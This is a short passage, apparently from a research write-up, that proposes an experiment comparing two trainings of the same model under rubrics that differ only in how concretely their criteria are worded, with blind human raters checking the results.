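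A direct test would train the same model twice, changing only the wording of the criteria and keeping their number, their weights and the judge the same. One rubric might reward a reply that "explains the cost well", and the other a reply that "states the bus fare and says that walking is free". People who had seen neither rubric would then compare the two trained models. As in the prompt experiments, raters would also need to score some responses under both wordings to check whether the rewording had changed what the rubric evaluates.
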